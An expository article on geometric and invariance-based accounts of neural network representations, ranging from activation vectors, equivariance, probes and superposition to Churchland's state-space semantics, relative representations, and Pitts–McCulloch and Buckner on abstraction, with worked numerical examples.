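# Geometric and invariance-based accounts of representation in neural networks

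## Activations as points in space, and the transformations that move them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It works in stages, called layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. The network computes these numbers using its weights, which are quantities adjusted during training. The numbers aren't labeled, so even the engineers who built a network often cannot say what a given list represents.

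Geometric accounts of representation treat each list of activations as a point in a space and locate meaning in the points' relative positions. Invariance-based accounts focus on what stays the same when something else changes, such as the camera angle, the wording of a sentence, the axes of the space, or the network itself. The two overlap heavily because much of geometry is the study of what certain transformations leave unchanged. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) traces this idea to the nineteenth-century mathematician Felix Klein.

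### From an input to a point

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes a basic layer as σ(Wx + b). The layer multiplies the input numbers x by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed function σ to each total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. Each output number belongs to one neuron. Transformer language models alternate these layers with attention layers, which mix information between the words of a text.

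Suppose the input is two numbers, 1 and 2, and the layer has three neurons with all constants at zero. One neuron adds the inputs and gets 3. Another doubles the second input and gets 4. The last subtracts the second input from the first and gets −1, which σ turns into 0. The layer's output, (3, 4, 0), is the activation vector for that input, and its three numbers are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Layers in working networks produce hundreds or thousands of numbers per input. Nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) uses the term representation space for the space containing one layer's activation vectors.

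A trained image network with a layer of the same size might give (3, 4, 0) for one photograph of a cat, (4, 3, 0) for another cat, (6, 8, 0) for a third cat and (0, 0, 5) for a car. There are several ways to measure how close two of these points are. Distance is the length of the straight line between them. The dot product multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results. Cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, and it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

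| First cat compared with | Distance | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| second cat (4, 3, 0) | 1.41 | 24 | 0.96 |
| third cat (6, 8, 0) | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| car (0, 0, 5) | 7.07 | 0 | 0 |

All three measures rank the car as least similar, but they disagree about the cats. The second cat is closest by distance, while the third is closest by cosine because it points in exactly the same direction, though it is twice as long. So a claim that two activation vectors are "similar" depends on a choice about whether length matters.

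A direction is an arrow in the space, regardless of where it starts. Subtracting one activation vector from another gives the arrow between them. In the best-known example, which uses vectors for single words, "king" minus "queen" was roughly equal to "man" minus "woman" (recounted in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). The dot product of a point with an arrow of length 1 measures how far the point lies along that arrow. In the toy network, the dot product with (0, 0, 1) is 5 for the car and 0 for every cat.

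Researchers hope that training arranges the points sensibly. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) describes an arrangement in which images of cats would gather in one region, images of cars would gather in another, and the point for a slowly rotating object would trace an unbroken path through the space.

### Sliding a photograph

A transformation is a rule that moves points. Sliding every pixel of a photograph two places to the right is a transformation of the input. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) gives three conditions that make a family of transformations a group: doing one and then another gives a member of the family, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and doing nothing is also a member. The quarter turns of a square form a group. Two of them make a half turn, and four return the square to its starting position. Cropping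 a photograph does not belong to any group, because no later step can restore the missing pixels. For the same reason, sliding belongs to a group only if pixels that leave at one edge come back in at the other.

Suppose the photograph is shrunk to a strip of five positions, with a cat at position 2. A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image networks, applies the same small detector at every position. Its output might be (0, 9, 0, 0, 0), which encodes the cat's position. If the cat slides two places to the right, the output also shifts two places and becomes (0, 0, 0, 9, 0). The layer is equivariant, meaning that when the input changes, the representation changes in a matching, predictable way. If the network then takes the largest number in the list as its "cat" score, the score is 9 both before and after the slide. A quantity that a transformation leaves unchanged, like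 this score, is called invariant.

Let x be the input, g a transformation and f the function the network computes. Invariance means f(g·x) = f(x). Equivariance means f(g·x) = g·f(x), where the g on the right is the corresponding transformation of the output. An equivariant output can be a single point rather than a map of positions. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a handwritten digit's centre point, which moves with the digit.

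Invariance is usually more useful than equivariance for naming the object in a picture, but it discards information. A network can calculate the cat score from the position code, but it can't recover the position from the score, and a robot needs the position to reach for the cat. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein recommend stacking several equivariant layers and putting the invariant step at the end, because a stack of purely invariant layers can compute fewer functions. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) likewise defines invariance only for changes that are irrelevant to the model's task. Group theory can't determine which changes are irrelevant, because that depends on the task.

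Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts of the image by design. They are not guaranteed to be equivariant to other transformations, such as rotating or mirroring the image, so researchers have to measure this. An early study, *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), found that activations in most layers of deep image networks change in an easily predictable way when the image is transformed, and that a linear map learned from examples captures the change.

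### Moving the axes

A researcher can also transform the representation space instead of the photograph. A quarter turn of the toy space in the plane of its first two axes moves the first cat from (3, 4, 0) to (−4, 3, 0) and the second from (4, 3, 0) to (−3, 4, 0). The distance between the two cats is still 1.41 and the cosine is still 0.96. Stretching the first axis of the original space tenfold moves the cats to (30, 4, 0) and (40, 3, 0). This increases the distance to about 10 and the cosine to above 0.99, even though the stretch is reversible and so loses no information.

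Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify transformations of activation space by what they preserve. Rotations preserve distances and angles. Uniform scaling changes distances but preserves angles, and therefore cosine similarities. Uneven stretching and shearing preserve neither distances nor angles, but they keep straight lines straight.

These transformations matter because the axes of a representation space depend partly on chance during training. Maiorca imagines two networks, trained separately on the same images, that both recognise a fluffy Persian cat. One places it at (0.82, −0.34, 0.91, …) in a space of 512 dimensions, the other at (−0.47, 0.65, −0.23, …) in a space of 2,048. Comparing these lists number by number would be uninformative. Anything the two networks have in common must be in the relations among points, such as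 which images lie close together.

The word "invariance" therefore covers two different claims. The claim that the cat score is invariant to sliding is about the network, and means that the score stays the same when the cat moves. Cosine's invariance to rotation is a property of the measure itself, which gives the same value when the axes are rotated, however the network behaves. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, the position code from the strip of five changes when the input slides, but the distance between two such codes stays the same when the space they lie in is rotated. Papers in this field often switch between the two senses, so it helps to check each time whether the input or the activation space is being transformed.

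### What researchers look for, and with what tools

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, such as the language of a sentence, the date of an event or the sentiment of a film review. The word is used loosely, and Lee and colleagues apply it to any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or change in a network's internal representations. A feature need not have its own neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes two features that lie along perpendicular axes, with one neuron for each. Rotating these directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular, and rotating them back recovers the original arrangement.

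A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a feature from activation vectors. Usually it computes the dot product of the vector and a fixed list of weights, then checks whether the result passes a threshold. In Levine's example, the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...", a probe can detect from the last word's activation vector that the subject is plural.

Steering means changing activation vectors while the network runs to see how its output changes. In the same sentence, adding a suitable vector at the last word makes "are" more likely relative to "is". Lee and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows the information is present in the activation vector, but finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention such as steering.

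Probes and steering vectors are both lists of numbers as long as the activation vector, but Yao and colleagues point out that they behave differently when the axes change. If the first coordinate of every activation is multiplied by ten, the first coordinate of a steering vector must also be multiplied by ten to have the same effect, while a probe's first weight must be divided by ten to give the same reading. Using a probe as a steering vector, or the reverse, therefore assumes a particular way of measuring angles and lengths.

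Superposition means storing more features than a space has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Levine illustrates it with five features in a plane, their directions 72° apart like the points of a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring features are active at full strength, reading off one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1, and the extra 0.31 is interference from its neighbour. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a space with many dimensions can hold far more features than a plane. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the extraction of millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model whose representation spaces have far fewer dimensions.

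How much superposition explains is in dispute. For years it was the leading explanation of why single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay presented as a working hypothesis, argues that most of those mixtures had more ordinary causes. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These results are evidence against the idea that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, but much weaker evidence against the idea that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions.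 The neurons in all of a transformer's layers add their output to one shared vector, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so even neurons with a single job each would have to share that space.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. A penalty during training keeps the number of directions per vector low. The resulting directions are often easier to interpret than neurons, but Levine raises the possibility that the dictionary is only a convenient new set of coordinates that the network itself does not use.

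A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, possibly bent, on which a set of activation vectors lies. The idea also applies to raw data. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, and, as Maiorca notes, natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of all such lists. Inside a network, one way to find a manifold is to vary a single concept and hold the rest fixed. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, describes the resulting shapes as two points for whether the gripper is open or shut, a curve for a distance, and an arc for the angle of the wrist. For language models, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) takes each weekday, averages the activation vectors from all prompts whose correct answer is that day, and fits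 a smooth curve through the averages. A probe can miss such a shape because it uses only a few directions, and the path can bend in any of the others without affecting the probe's accuracy.

Accounts that use these tools share the idea that what an activation vector means, or how general the knowledge behind it is, lies in geometric structure that stays stable under some set of changes. On one view, meaning is a place in a pattern of similarities, so a state stands for cats because it lies near the states for dogs and far from those for trucks. Another view identifies generality with what survives a transformation, as the cat score survives the slide. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts are directions and that features add as vectors. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues instead that many concepts are curved surfaces,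 which straight directions describe badly. Sceptics answer that geometry alone cannot determine what a state is about. These views disagree about which changes of coordinates leave a representation the same, where the shapes come from, whether separately trained networks share a geometry (as the Platonic representation hypothesis claims), whether networks compute with the shapes that researchers find in them, and whether stable geometry predicts success on new cases.

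## The view that meaning is a place in a pattern of similarities

The philosopher Paul Churchland, in *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), argues that a concept is a region of activation space, and that its content, or what it is about, comes from the region's position relative to other regions. The axes of the space need no meaning of their own. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, the view's best-known critics, named it state-space semantics. They think concepts are something like words in an inner language, each with its own causal link to a thing in the world, so a concept's meaning does not depend on its neighbours.

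### Regions and prototypes

Churchland's standard example is a network that sorts photographs of faces. During training, the activation vectors in its middle layer separate into groups. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, depict this kind of result as a space that a surface divides into parts, each with a prototype at its centre. The prototype is the most typical case of a concept, and a photograph counts as an instance of that concept if its activation vector falls in the same part as the prototype.

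This layout shows much of what the network has learned. In a face network built by the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell, women's faces occupy one part of the space and men's faces another, and faces that are hard to classify lie near the boundary. The network also recognised a woman called Mary in a photograph with a grey bar covering a fifth of her face, including her eyes. When Cottrell's team turned the middle layer's activation vector back into an image, it showed a whole face with roughly the right eyes. The information about her eyes had to come from training, and Churchland regards a layout that can fill in such missing features as knowledge about faces.

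Churchland's main argument against Fodor and Lepore uses the example of socks. No law of nature connects socks, as such, with anything that happens in the eye. Socks vary in colour, size and shape, and most of the clues that something is a sock also turn up in slippers, mittens or hand puppets. A network can recognise socks only by combining many weak clues, which requires information about how socks differ from those other things. So the causal link between socks and the concept of a sock depends on the surrounding pattern of similarities. Churchland's slogan for this is "No Representation Without at least Some Comprehension". The argument is convincing about how recognition works but less convincing about meaning, because a critic can accept that background knowledge keeps the link working and still hold that the link alone determines what the concept is about.

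If the view is right, sameness of meaning comes in degrees. Each person's layout reflects what that person has learned, so no two people have exactly the same concept of a sock. Churchland finds it somewhat remarkable that people understand each other at all.

### Earlier versions in psychology

Psychologists had a version of this idea well before neural networks became common. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people how similar the shapes of US states were, and people gave much the same pattern of answers from the names alone as from the outlines. They concluded that an inner state need not resemble the thing it represents. The inner state for a square doesn't have to be square, but it should be closer to the inner state for a rectangle than to the one for a green flash or the taste of a fruit. Shepard and Chipman called this second-order isomorphism because the match is between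 two sets of relations, the similarities among things and the similarities among inner states.

Second-order isomorphism leaves open where one concept ends and the next begins. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) that natural concepts are convex regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. If two shades both count as red, so does any shade between them. "Red or green" is not convex, because the line from a red to a green passes through shades that are neither. Convexity fits well with prototypes, because assigning every point to the nearest prototype by straight-line distance always produces convex regions.

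Gärdenfors's axes stand for qualities such as hue and brightness, whereas Churchland's are just the outputs of neurons. This difference matters more for distance than for convexity. Stretching or shearing a space keeps straight lines straight, so convex regions stay convex, but it can change which prototype is nearest.

### Comparing networks that have different neurons

If meaning is relative position, there must be a way to tell whether two networks have the same layout, even when one network's layer has three neurons and the other's has ten. Fodor and Lepore saw this as a serious problem because they thought two spaces could match only if their dimensions already had the same meanings.

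Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied with a method that they developed further in 2000. The method is to run the same inputs through both networks, measure the straight-line distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network, and calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. For m inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 entries, however many neurons the layers have. A correlation of 1 means that the two lists have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

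Suppose a layer with two neurons puts a cat at (0, 0), a dog at (5, 0) and a truck at (5, 12). The table lists several transformations of this space and, for each one, the correlation between the new distances and the old ones.

| Transformation | Cat | Dog | Truck | Cat–dog | Dog–truck | Cat–truck | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (5, 0) | (5, 12) | 5 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
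| Shift by (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (6, 2) | (6, 14) | 5 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Quarter turn | (0, 0) | (0, 5) | (−12, 5) | 5 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Mirror image | (0, 0) | (−5, 0) | (−5, 12) | 5 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Double in size | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 24) | 10 | 24 | 26 | 1 |
| Stretch first axis tenfold | (0, 0) | (50, 0) | (50, 12) | 50 | 12 | 51.4 | −0.37 |

Shifting, rotating, mirroring and uniform scaling don't affect the correlation, and neither does the number of neurons. A three-neuron layer with the cat at (1, 2, 7), the dog at (1, 12, 7) and the truck at (25, 12, 7) also gives a correlation of 1, because its distances are 10, 24 and 26. But the uneven stretch leaves the dog closer to the truck than to the cat and makes the correlation negative, even though a later layer could reverse the stretch exactly.

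The correlation also ignores a change that Laakso and Cottrell do not list, which is adding the same amount to every distance. Distances of 105, 112 and 113 correlate perfectly with 5, 12 and 13, yet they belong to an almost equilateral triangle, in which the dog is nearly as far from the cat as the truck is. So a perfect score doesn't guarantee that two layouts have the same shape. Churchland offers another score, where d and d′ are matching distances in the two networks:

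similarity = 1 − average of |d − d′| / (d + d′)

This formula gives the almost equilateral triangle a score of only 0.16. But it gives the doubled triangle 0.67, so it treats a change in overall size as a change in meaning unless someone rescales the spaces first.

### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell tested their method on networks that sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were 627 measurements of how strongly a sample reflected light at different wavelengths. They presented these in four encodings, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

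- The "real" encoding gave the network 12 numbers between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" encoding wrote each of the 12 numbers as eight binary digits, which made 96 inputs.
- The "gaussian" encoding represented each number as a bump of activity across five input units.
- The "sequential" encoding left out the light measurements and gave only the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627. The list was in order of colour, so the place still carried some information about colour.

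For each encoding, they trained five networks from different random starting weights, each with three neurons in the middle ("hidden") layer. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were all above 0.87. The correlations between networks with different encodings are more interesting, particularly when compared with the correlations between the inputs.

| Encodings compared | Correlation between inputs | Correlation between hidden layers |
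|---|---|---|
| Real and gaussian | nearly 1 | above 0.8 |
| Binary with real or gaussian | about 0.6 | above 0.8 |
| Sequential with the others | almost none | somewhat lower |

The agreement between the real and gaussian networks is weak evidence, because their inputs already had almost the same geometry. The binary networks are a better test, and in that test the hidden layers agreed more closely than the inputs did. Agreement was lowest for the sequential encoding, which is the hardest test.

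The second experiment varied the size of the hidden layer from one neuron to ten, using the sequential encoding and a version of the real encoding lengthened to 61 numbers. Networks with one or two hidden neurons failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the hidden layers of networks of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.934 when the networks used the same encoding, but only about 0.3 when they used different encodings. The hidden layers' correlation with their inputs averaged 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so they were not simply copying those inputs.

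Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason for this low figure. Runs in the second experiment could stop soon after 500 passes through the data, while the first allowed up to 10,000. Even if they were right, the result shows that networks can learn to sort the same colours into the same categories without having very similar geometries. The high scores also call for caution, because all the networks were trained to sort colours into the same five categories. Any network that gathers each category into a tight clump will have short distances within categories and long ones between them. That alone produces a good deal of correlation, however the clumps are arranged. The experiments answer the objection that spaces with different dimensions cannot be compared, but they are weaker evidence that networks with different senses arrive at the same concepts.

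Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to a wider range of networks and got mixed results. Networks that categorised colours developed consistent layouts that matched human judgements of colour similarity. Networks that recognised faces could differ from one another in their layouts, and the relations between their face categories did not always match any intuitive idea of which faces look alike. This is a difficulty for Churchland, whose favourite example is faces. One possible explanation is that the properties of light already give colours an order, while individual faces leave a network more freedom in how to arrange them.

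### Matching the points without labels

The correlation method requires knowing which point in one network goes with which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell paired points that came from the same colour sample. The philosopher Evan Tiffany objected that this brings causal links to the world back into a theory that was supposed to do without them.

Churchland replied that the concepts can be paired using the shapes alone. Suppose two networks each recognise members of four families, so that each has four prototypes forming the corners of an irregular solid. With the labels removed, one can lay the longest edge of one solid along the longest edge of the other and rotate it until the corners coincide, trying the mirror image as well. Corners that coincide have the same meaning. The triangle in the table can be matched in the same way because its sides all have different lengths, and only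 the shortest can be the one between cat and dog. Real networks will never match exactly, so in practice one looks for the best fit. A symmetrical shape would fit in more than one way, leaving the translation undecided, but Churchland thinks training is very unlikely to produce one.

In 2007 this was a thought experiment with four points. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) reports something similar with 1,024. The researchers trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design and training data, then aligned their activation spaces without information about which points matched. They "stitched" the networks together by feeding the activations of one into the later layers of the other. In many cases the stitched networks were about as accurate as they were with a rotation fitted to all 1,024 known pairs. This supports Churchland's claim that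 a layout can contain enough information to identify its own points, at least when the networks are this similar. Minds with different senses and histories are a much harder case.

### From dissimilarity tables to anchors

Neuroscientists now use a method closely related to the one from 1998. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis, which records how differently a system responds to the two stimuli in each pair, in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. Researchers can make one table for a brain region and another for a computer model, then compare them without working out which brain cell corresponds to which artificial neuron.

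The table records how far apart two stimuli are, but not which properties separate them. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers have drawn mistaken conclusions about mechanisms from such comparisons, and that these mistakes could explain contradictory findings about whether deep networks represent images as primates do. Brown and Farivar add, in *The topology of representational geometry*, that comparing dissimilarities pair by pair cannot capture the overall shape of a space. There are now many competing measures, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete" with them.

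Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, used similarities to connect networks as well as to compare them. They choose a set of inputs as anchors, a₁ to aₘ, and describe every other input x by the cosines between its activation vector e(x) and those of the anchors:

r(x) = ( cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₘ)) )

This is very nearly Churchland's theory of content written as a formula, since it replaces a point's coordinates with its similarities to other points. In the toy network from the previous section, the cats are at (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0) and the car is at (0, 0, 5). If the first cat and the car are the anchors, the relative representation of the second cat is (0.96, 0). Rotating, mirroring or rescaling the space leaves these numbers unchanged, but shifting it can change them. If every first coordinate increases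 by 10, the second cat's relative representation becomes (1.00, 0.87), and it now appears to resemble the car. Moschella and colleagues accept this limitation because networks commonly include a step that centres their activations.

Their main test was stitching with no extra training. They trained a classifier on relative representations from one network and tested it on those from another. For example, they trained a classifier to tell positive from negative product reviews using an English model's relative representations, then tested it on a Spanish model's relative representations of Spanish reviews. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. The classifier scored 83 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 on English reviews. A classifier that used ordinary activation vectors scored 44 on the Spanish reviews, no better than guessing.

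Results with images varied more. For networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, relative representations cut the stitching error by a factor of 5 to 35. A caption in the paper puts the gain at up to two orders of magnitude, which is more than its numbers support. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the angles carried over much of the information, but far from all of it. Stitched pairs scored between 31 and 62, compared with 73 to 82 when the classifier and the activations came from the same network.

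Later researchers kept the idea of describing points by their relations and changed most of the details. Maiorca, who worked on the original method, has since developed versions based on several other geometric properties and applied the approach to brain scans of different people looking at the same things. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) replaces cosines with distances measured along the curved surface on which the activations lie, and its method can stitch image networks together using only five anchors. *ReLATE* (2026) links image models to text models using anchors that are learned instead of being inputs. Training adjusts them freely until matching images and captions have similar descriptions.

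*Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Zorah Lähner and Michael Moeller that a simpler method, a linear map from one network's space to another's, can work as well as anchors. Successful stitching is therefore evidence that two spaces have related geometries, but it doesn't show that similarity to anchors is the best description of what they share.

The original method works badly between language models. In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) passed 3,300 simple template sentences through four small models from the GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma families. For each test sentence, they took its relative representation in one model and looked for the closest match in another. With random anchors and cosines, the closest match was the same sentence only 0.3% to 10% of the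 time. Their improved method raised this to between 82% and 96%.

The improved method makes two changes. It replaces random anchors with learned averages of many inputs, which are closer to Churchland's prototypes than single examples are. It also replaces the cosine with a "whitened" similarity:

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Here x and a are the activation vectors of the input and the anchor, μ is the average activation vector, and Σ describes how widely the activations spread in each direction. Subtracting μ removes the effect of shifts, and dividing by the spread removes the effect of uneven stretching. Svendsen and colleagues found that both changes were necessary, as whitening with random anchors often did worse than the original method.

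This result complicates the view that meaning is relative position. Moschella and colleagues assumed that training the same kind of network again preserves the angles between activation vectors. Between these language models, the raw angles were unreliable, and the shared pattern appeared only after whitening, which corrects for how each model's activations spread. Churchland could accept the correction and say that content depends on corrected similarities. But if the cat, the dog and the truck were the only data, whitening would make all three equally far apart, because stretching and shearing can turn any triangle into any other. This would erase the pattern that was supposed to carry their meaning. A whitened comparison is informative only when there are many more points than dimensions. In one image test, Svendsen and colleagues needed roughly 5 to 15 matched inputs per dimension to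 get close to the best performance.

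## The view that generality is what survives a transformation

Churchland's account must specify which differences between activation vectors matter, and the whitening experiments show how much can depend on that choice. Another tradition starts from transformations, and holds that knowing something general, such as what a square is, means having a state that stays the same when a square moves, grows or turns.

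### Averaging over a group

In *How We Know Universals*, Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch (1947) wanted to explain how a brain could recognise a chord at any pitch or a shape at any size. They defined a figure as what a group of transformations leaves unchanged. Sliding a square across the visual field activates different cells, but the figure remains the same. They described a net of neurons that gives the same output for every version of a figure.

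Let φ be a pattern of activity and f any rule that turns a pattern into a number. The net applies each of the group's N transformations T to φ, calculates f for each result, and takes the average:

a = (1/N) × the sum of f[Tφ] over every T in the group

Suppose four cells form a ring, and the group consists of the four shifts around it, including the shift by zero. In the pattern 1100, the first two cells are active. The table compares two choices of f.

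| Pattern | All four shifts | Cell 1 × cell 2 | Average | Cell 1 alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1100, 0110, 0011, 1001 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 1010 | 1010, 0101, 1010, 0101 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 1000 | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 |

Shifting the input can't change the average. If the pattern starts as 0110 instead of 1100, its shifts are 0110, 0011, 1001 and 1100. These are the same four patterns in a different order, and order doesn't affect a sum. More generally, if a transformation S has already moved the input, the net adds up f[TSφ] instead of f[Tφ]. As T runs through the group, TS also reaches every member exactly once, so the sum is the same. The argument requires the transformations to form a group, so the cells form a ring rather than a row.

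The table also shows why one invariant is not enough. The product separates 1100 from 1010 but gives 0 for both 1010 and 1000. Cell 1 alone separates 1010 from 1000 but not 1010 from 1100. Pitts and McCulloch concluded that a complete description of a figure generally takes a family of such averages, with as many dimensions as the original sheet of cells, though an animal that needs to distinguish only a few shapes could use far fewer. Invariance alone does not make a rule useful, since a rule that outputs 7 for every pattern is invariant but cannot tell any patterns apart.

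An invariant state doesn't have to look like the figure it represents. Pitts and McCulloch imagine a square that grows and shrinks on a sheet of cells, while a second sheet responds only to its corners. Over a full cycle the corners trace four spokes, and this spoked shape would be the brain's code for a square of any size. Shepard and Chipman made a similar point about internal representations of squares 23 years later.

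The paper also describes a mechanism that works without averaging. A reflex turns the eyes towards the centre of brightness, so a square ends up in the middle of the visual field wherever it first appeared. Engineers now call this canonicalization, which means moving every input to a standard position before any other processing.

### Locke's triangle and the trouble with chairs

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses invariance to address an old puzzle about abstract ideas in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018). John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle can't be equilateral, scalene or right-angled, but must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this because nobody can picture such a triangle. He and David Hume proposed that people reason with particular triangles that stand in for all the others, but they had no account of how the mind picks suitable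 examples.

Strict invariance works well for mathematical ideas. For instance, the number of things in a set is the same whatever order someone counts them in. Strict invariance fails for everyday categories such as chairs, which resemble one another in various ways but have no essence common to all of them. Nobody can write down a group of transformations that turns any chair into any other chair and never into a stool.

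Buckner's solution is to treat invariance as a matter of degree. Nuisance variables, such as size, position and angle, change how a thing looks or sounds without changing what it is. He defines one way of representing things as more abstract than another, for a given range of classification tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation that makes those tasks hard. He argues that image networks achieve this tolerance in stages, through a process he calls transformational abstraction, until they represent a cat seen from the front as closer to a cat seen from behind than to a dog seen from the front. On this account, Locke's general triangle is a region of the network's representational space that covers every kind of triangle without being a picture of any of them.

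The geometric part of this account comes from the neuroscientists James DiCarlo and David Cox, who described vision in 2007 as untangling. As an object turns and moves, the activation vectors it produces spread over a manifold. Early in visual processing, the manifolds of different objects are tangled together like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Later stages unfold them until a flat boundary can separate one object from another. *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* (2023) explains DiCarlo's hypothesis that each patch of the visual cortex performs the same small task of making its output less tangled than its input.

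The ring of four cells can illustrate untangling. Suppose one category contains 1100 and its shifts, and the other contains 1010 and 0101. The average pattern in both categories is (½, ½, ½, ½), so any weighted sum of the cells has the same average over both, and no threshold on that sum can separate them. A detector σ(x + y − 1), where σ replaces negative numbers with zero, gives 1 if neighbouring cells x and y are both active and 0 otherwise. When the detector is applied to all four neighbouring pairs, the largest result is 1 for every pattern in the first category and 0 for every pattern in the second, so a threshold on the largest result separates the categories.

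These two steps are convolution and max-pooling, the main operations of the image networks that Buckner discusses. Convolution makes a network sensitive to a feature, and pooling makes it tolerant of changes in the feature's position. Buckner's test case was a set of photographs in 20 categories, of which chairs were the hardest. Several networks identified chairs with 50% to 70% accuracy, which was impressive for the time.

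Buckner also suggests an answer to Hume's problem. A system could produce examples of a category by running the transformations backwards. This works only if the system retains the nuisance information. Max-pooling discards some of it, but Buckner cites a 2016 study by Hong and colleagues that found that information about nuisance variables was most accessible in the deepest layers of trained networks. So a network can become tolerant of changes in position without losing information about position, as long as it stores information about category and position separately.

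### Similar in what respect?

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, argues that this kind of abstraction can never produce concepts. A red triangle is similar to a red square in colour and to a green triangle in shape. A system that has only similarities to work with can identify the relevant respect in each comparison only by referring to earlier cases that were similar in the same way. It must then identify the relevant respect in those cases too, which starts an infinite regress. Lopes takes this argument from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who used it against empiricist theories of abstraction.

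Lopes also argues, as Fodor did, that explaining concepts through similarity is circular. A concept must have exactly the same content each time it occurs, or it could not be used in logic. Image networks build their categories from similarities. But to call two things similar, one must already be able to name the identical respect in which they are alike, so the explanation assumes the identity it was supposed to explain.

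Pitts and McCulloch's version holds up well against both charges. In the ring, 1100 and 0011 are the same figure because a shift carries one to the other, whether or not either resembles anything seen before. The group specifies the respect in which they are the same. Being the same figure is also all-or-nothing, while a chain of small resemblances can lead from a chair to a stool. But something else, such as evolution or an engineer, has to supply the group.

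Buckner can't use this reply for chairs, because he has given up on exact groups for them. Even so, the regress looks weak as an objection to networks. A trained detector responds to red because of its weights, without looking up earlier red things, and the calculation ends after a fixed number of layers. The circularity charge is harder to dismiss. The chair photographs were grouped together in training because people had labelled them "chair", so the sameness of the category came from the labellers. However, Buckner's claim is narrower than the one Lopes attacks. He sets aside concepts in the strict sense, with shared standards of correctness, and tries to explain only how an individual sorts things into categories.

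Lopes proposes a hybrid. A network learns something triangle-like, and when an input comes close enough, it triggers a separate symbol for triangles in a language of thought, which can then take part in logic. Lopes acknowledges that defenders of networks could instead accept the regress and deny that thought needs exactly identical contents, so the dispute is about whether approximate sameness is enough for reasoning.

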